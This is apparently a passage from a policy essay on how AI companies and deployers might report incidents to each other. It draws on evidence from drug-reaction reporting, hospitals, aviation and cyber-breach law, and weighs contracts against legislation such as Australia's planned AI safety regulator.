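Doctors have had official channels for reporting suspected drug reactions since the 1960s, but they still don't report most of them. In *Under-Reporting of Adverse Drug Reactions*, Lorna Hazell and Saad Shakir (2006) reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries. Researchers in each study had searched intensively for reactions, for example by reading patients' records, so Hazell and Shakir could estimate the share that never reached the official reporting system. The median was 94%, and the middle half of the estimates ran from 82% to 98%. Among studies of particular serious reactions to particular drugs, the median was still 85%.

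These figures probably overstate the loss of useful information, since many of the missing reports would have described mild reactions that were already well known. The studies also varied widely in method. They mostly concern individual doctors, for whom reporting is voluntary in many countries, whereas an AI contract would bind organisations.

Hospitals are a closer comparison with deployers, and their record isn't much better. In 1986, the US government's audit office found that hospitals reported fewer than 1% of problems with medical devices to the federal regulator, and that they were less likely to report the more serious ones. They had no legal duty to report until Congress created one in 1990. In 2012, the inspector general of the US health department compared patients' records with hospitals' internal incident systems and found that staff hadn't reported 86% of harmful events. A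 2025 follow-up, using patients from 2018, found that hospitals had failed to capture about half. That looks like progress, although the two reviews may have counted events slightly differently.

Fear only partly explains why people don't report. Elena Lopez-Gonzalez and colleagues reviewed 45 studies of why health workers don't report drug reactions. In 95% of the studies, one reason was the belief that only severe reactions need reporting. Lack of time or interest appeared in 77%, and fear of looking foolish over a mere suspicion in 72%. The inspector general also found that many hospital staff hadn't recognised events as reportable. For an AI contract, this suggests that a short form and a clear list of examples might bring in as many reports as a promise not to punish anyone.

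### Making reports safer to send

Aviation has the best-known example of a no-penalty rule. The US aviation regulator generally won't penalise pilots for an unintentional violation if they report it within ten days to a system run by NASA. The protection doesn't cover accidents or crimes. The system receives roughly 100,000 reports a year, though that total can't show how many would have been filed without the protection.

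A change in Danish law gives a better idea of the effect. In 2001, Denmark made air traffic controllers' reports confidential and protected the controllers from punishment. Peter Majgård Nørbjerg wrote in 2003 that the country's air traffic service received more than 900 reports in the first year, up from about 15 the year before. The law also made reporting compulsory, so the protection can't explain the whole increase, but it probably contributed to a rise that large.

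A contract between AI companies could borrow the rule as follows. This clause is an illustration:

> A report sent within the agreed time is not an admission of fault. The recipient may not end this agreement, withhold payment or claim an indemnity because of the report itself. The recipient keeps any claim it would have had if it had learned the same facts another way.

The last sentence matters because the clause should protect a firm that reports a fault without excusing the fault. But it also weakens the promise, because the city could still sue over the misranked calls, and a nervous firm may not see much difference between being sued for the fault and being punished for reporting it. The city would also find it hard to prove that it let a contract expire for some other reason.

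More fundamentally, a contract that limits the use of reports as evidence binds only the companies that sign it. The software firm and the model company can agree not to quote each other's reports in court, but their agreement doesn't bind the woman's husband or a prosecutor. Wider protection requires legislation. In the United States, a 2005 law keeps much of what hospitals send to approved patient safety organisations out of lawsuits, while leaving patients' original medical records available. An AI law could similarly shield the companies' analysis but not the logs, so the husband could still find out what the software did.

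Legal protection doesn't guarantee that companies will report, and they also need to get something useful back. A 2015 US law shielded companies from liability when they shared information about cyber threats with the government, but the number of participants in the main sharing system fell from 304 in 2020 to 135 in 2022, according to the Department of Homeland Security's inspector general.

### Making silence more expensive

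Medicine has strong evidence that audits find events nobody reported. In a study of 795 patients' records at three US hospitals, David Classen and colleagues (2011) found 354 adverse events through a structured review, while the hospitals' voluntary reporting systems had picked up four. A comparable audit of the call-ranking software would be much cheaper, since an auditor could read 50 logged ranking changes a month and check whether the urgent ones led to reports. The audit would miss harm that leaves no trace in the logs, such as harm from a low ranking that nobody questioned.

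Financial penalties for failing to report are easy to write into a contract, but they only work if someone is likely to notice a missing report. In 2016, hackers took information about 57 million people from Uber, and US state laws required the company to notify many of them. Uber instead paid the hackers $100,000 and kept quiet for about a year. It later paid $148 million to settle with the states. The notification laws had existed for years but didn't deter Uber, perhaps because it expected to get away with it. The AI Act's future fines for missing supplier agreements won't deter companies from withholding reports from each other, because the Act doesn't expressly require those reports.

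The model company could instead suspend a customer that hides incidents. This is a powerful threat, but it is often unusable because cutting off the call-ranking software would harm callers for the firm's failure to report. Suspension makes more sense when continued use is itself dangerous. For other breaches, the model company could require an extra audit at the firm's expense, or refuse to let the firm use the model in new high-stakes products until it has filed its overdue reports.

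Insurers could make prompt reporting a condition of cover. They see claims from many companies and can charge careless ones more. But experience with cybersecurity insurance is discouraging. For *How Privilege Undermines Cybersecurity* (2023), Daniel Schwarcz, Josephine Wolff and Daniel Woods interviewed more than 60 people who deal with data breaches. They found that insurers commonly send a breached company to a lawyer first, and that lawyers often discourage investigators from writing down their findings, in case a claimant obtains them. Insurers care mainly about the size of the claim, so a policy would have to explicitly require a factual report to the supplier. A harsh condition could also hurt victims, because a firm that lost its cover over a late report might have no money to compensate them.

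### Reporting to a public body

Of these remedies, only a public channel reaches people who are not party to any contract. It also lets a small firm avoid accusing its supplier directly. Who receives the reports matters too. American pilots, for example, send theirs to NASA, which cannot punish them and removes names before sharing the lessons.

Reports from the public can add a lot. Britain began accepting reports of drug reactions from patients nationally in 2005. Over the following two years, patients sent 5,180 of the 26,129 reports, about a fifth, according to an evaluation by Anthony Avery and colleagues. But while patients know which drug they took, someone whose emergency call or job application went wrong often can't tell whether AI was involved. A public reporting channel for AI will therefore work only where deployers disclose that they use AI.

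A public body that receives safety reports also has to pass the information on to the model company. If it only stores the reports, the company learns nothing from them, and integrators may conclude that they no longer need to tell the company themselves. The law could require the body to forward safety information within a few days, without naming the reporter.

### Contract or law

Critics of private reporting agreements have a strong case because the party with more bargaining power usually writes the contract, and the big model companies don't promise in their standard terms to warn deployers about faulty models. The public usually can't enforce the terms. English law lets outsiders enforce a contract meant to benefit them, but companies can exclude that right and routinely do. A model company and an integrator could therefore agree to tell each other nothing without the people at risk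 ever finding out.

Australia has concluded that it needs a law. In November, the government accepted all 18 recommendations of its review of the Medicare breach, including one to consider "mandatory, time-bound AI safety reporting" (Bot Mutiny, *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes*, 2026). It plans to create an AI safety regulator and require AI companies to report hacks (Stanciuc, *Australia plans AI safety regulator after OpenAI agent breach*, 2026). The rules would apply to companies that develop and operate frontier models (Telecompaper, *Australia plans AI safety regulator and mandatory incident reporting*). They would cover another breach like Medicare's, but probably not a small firm's call-ranking software.

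The usual reply is that no statute can specify working procedures for every supply chain. Legislators can't know whom to call at the software firm outside office hours or which log holds the model version. Perez's work on a related problem, how to stop an AI system that is causing harm, offers some support for this. He surveyed 40 AI laws and other governance instruments and found only seven with binding requirements on stopping. None fully explained how companies should coordinate a stop, what evidence they must preserve or when they may restart. He also analysed 1,213 harmful incidents, coded by two language models, and found that nobody stopped the AI in roughly 80% of them. For AI agents, the missing element was mostly the technical ability to stop them, which neither a statute nor a contract provides by itself.

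The reply is right about procedures, but it doesn't justify leaving the duty itself to the contract. Drug law and the EU's rules for financial firms both fix the main duties and let the companies settle the details. An AI law could likewise require reports in both directions, protect the people who send them and give outsiders a right to a warning, while leaving the companies to agree on forms, contacts and tests. An integrator with little bargaining power would then no longer have to negotiate for the duty to report.

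The main argument for contracts in the meantime is speed. Two companies can add a reporting clause this month, while the EU has postponed most of its high-risk rules until at least December 2027 and Australia expects to legislate in 2027.

National laws will also be hard to apply when the model, the integrator and the victim are in different countries. Schwab and colleagues note that countries without a frontier developer have to govern models made by companies they can't license or tax. They argue that these countries can't bind the leading laboratories by treaty on their own, but could build the "operational machinery" around international agreements and close gaps in their own laws without waiting for a treaty. They also cite a more pessimistic view from Chatham House, a British research institute, that serious global coordination will become possible only after a cross-border AI crisis,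 and only by building on existing institutions.

Countries could take some modest steps without waiting for a crisis, such as publishing a list of emergency contacts for AI incidents and accepting the same short first notice. OpenAI's email about the Medicare portal arrived at 2.42 in the morning in a mailbox that staff checked once a day, although Services Australia also had a cybersecurity centre with analysts on duty all night.
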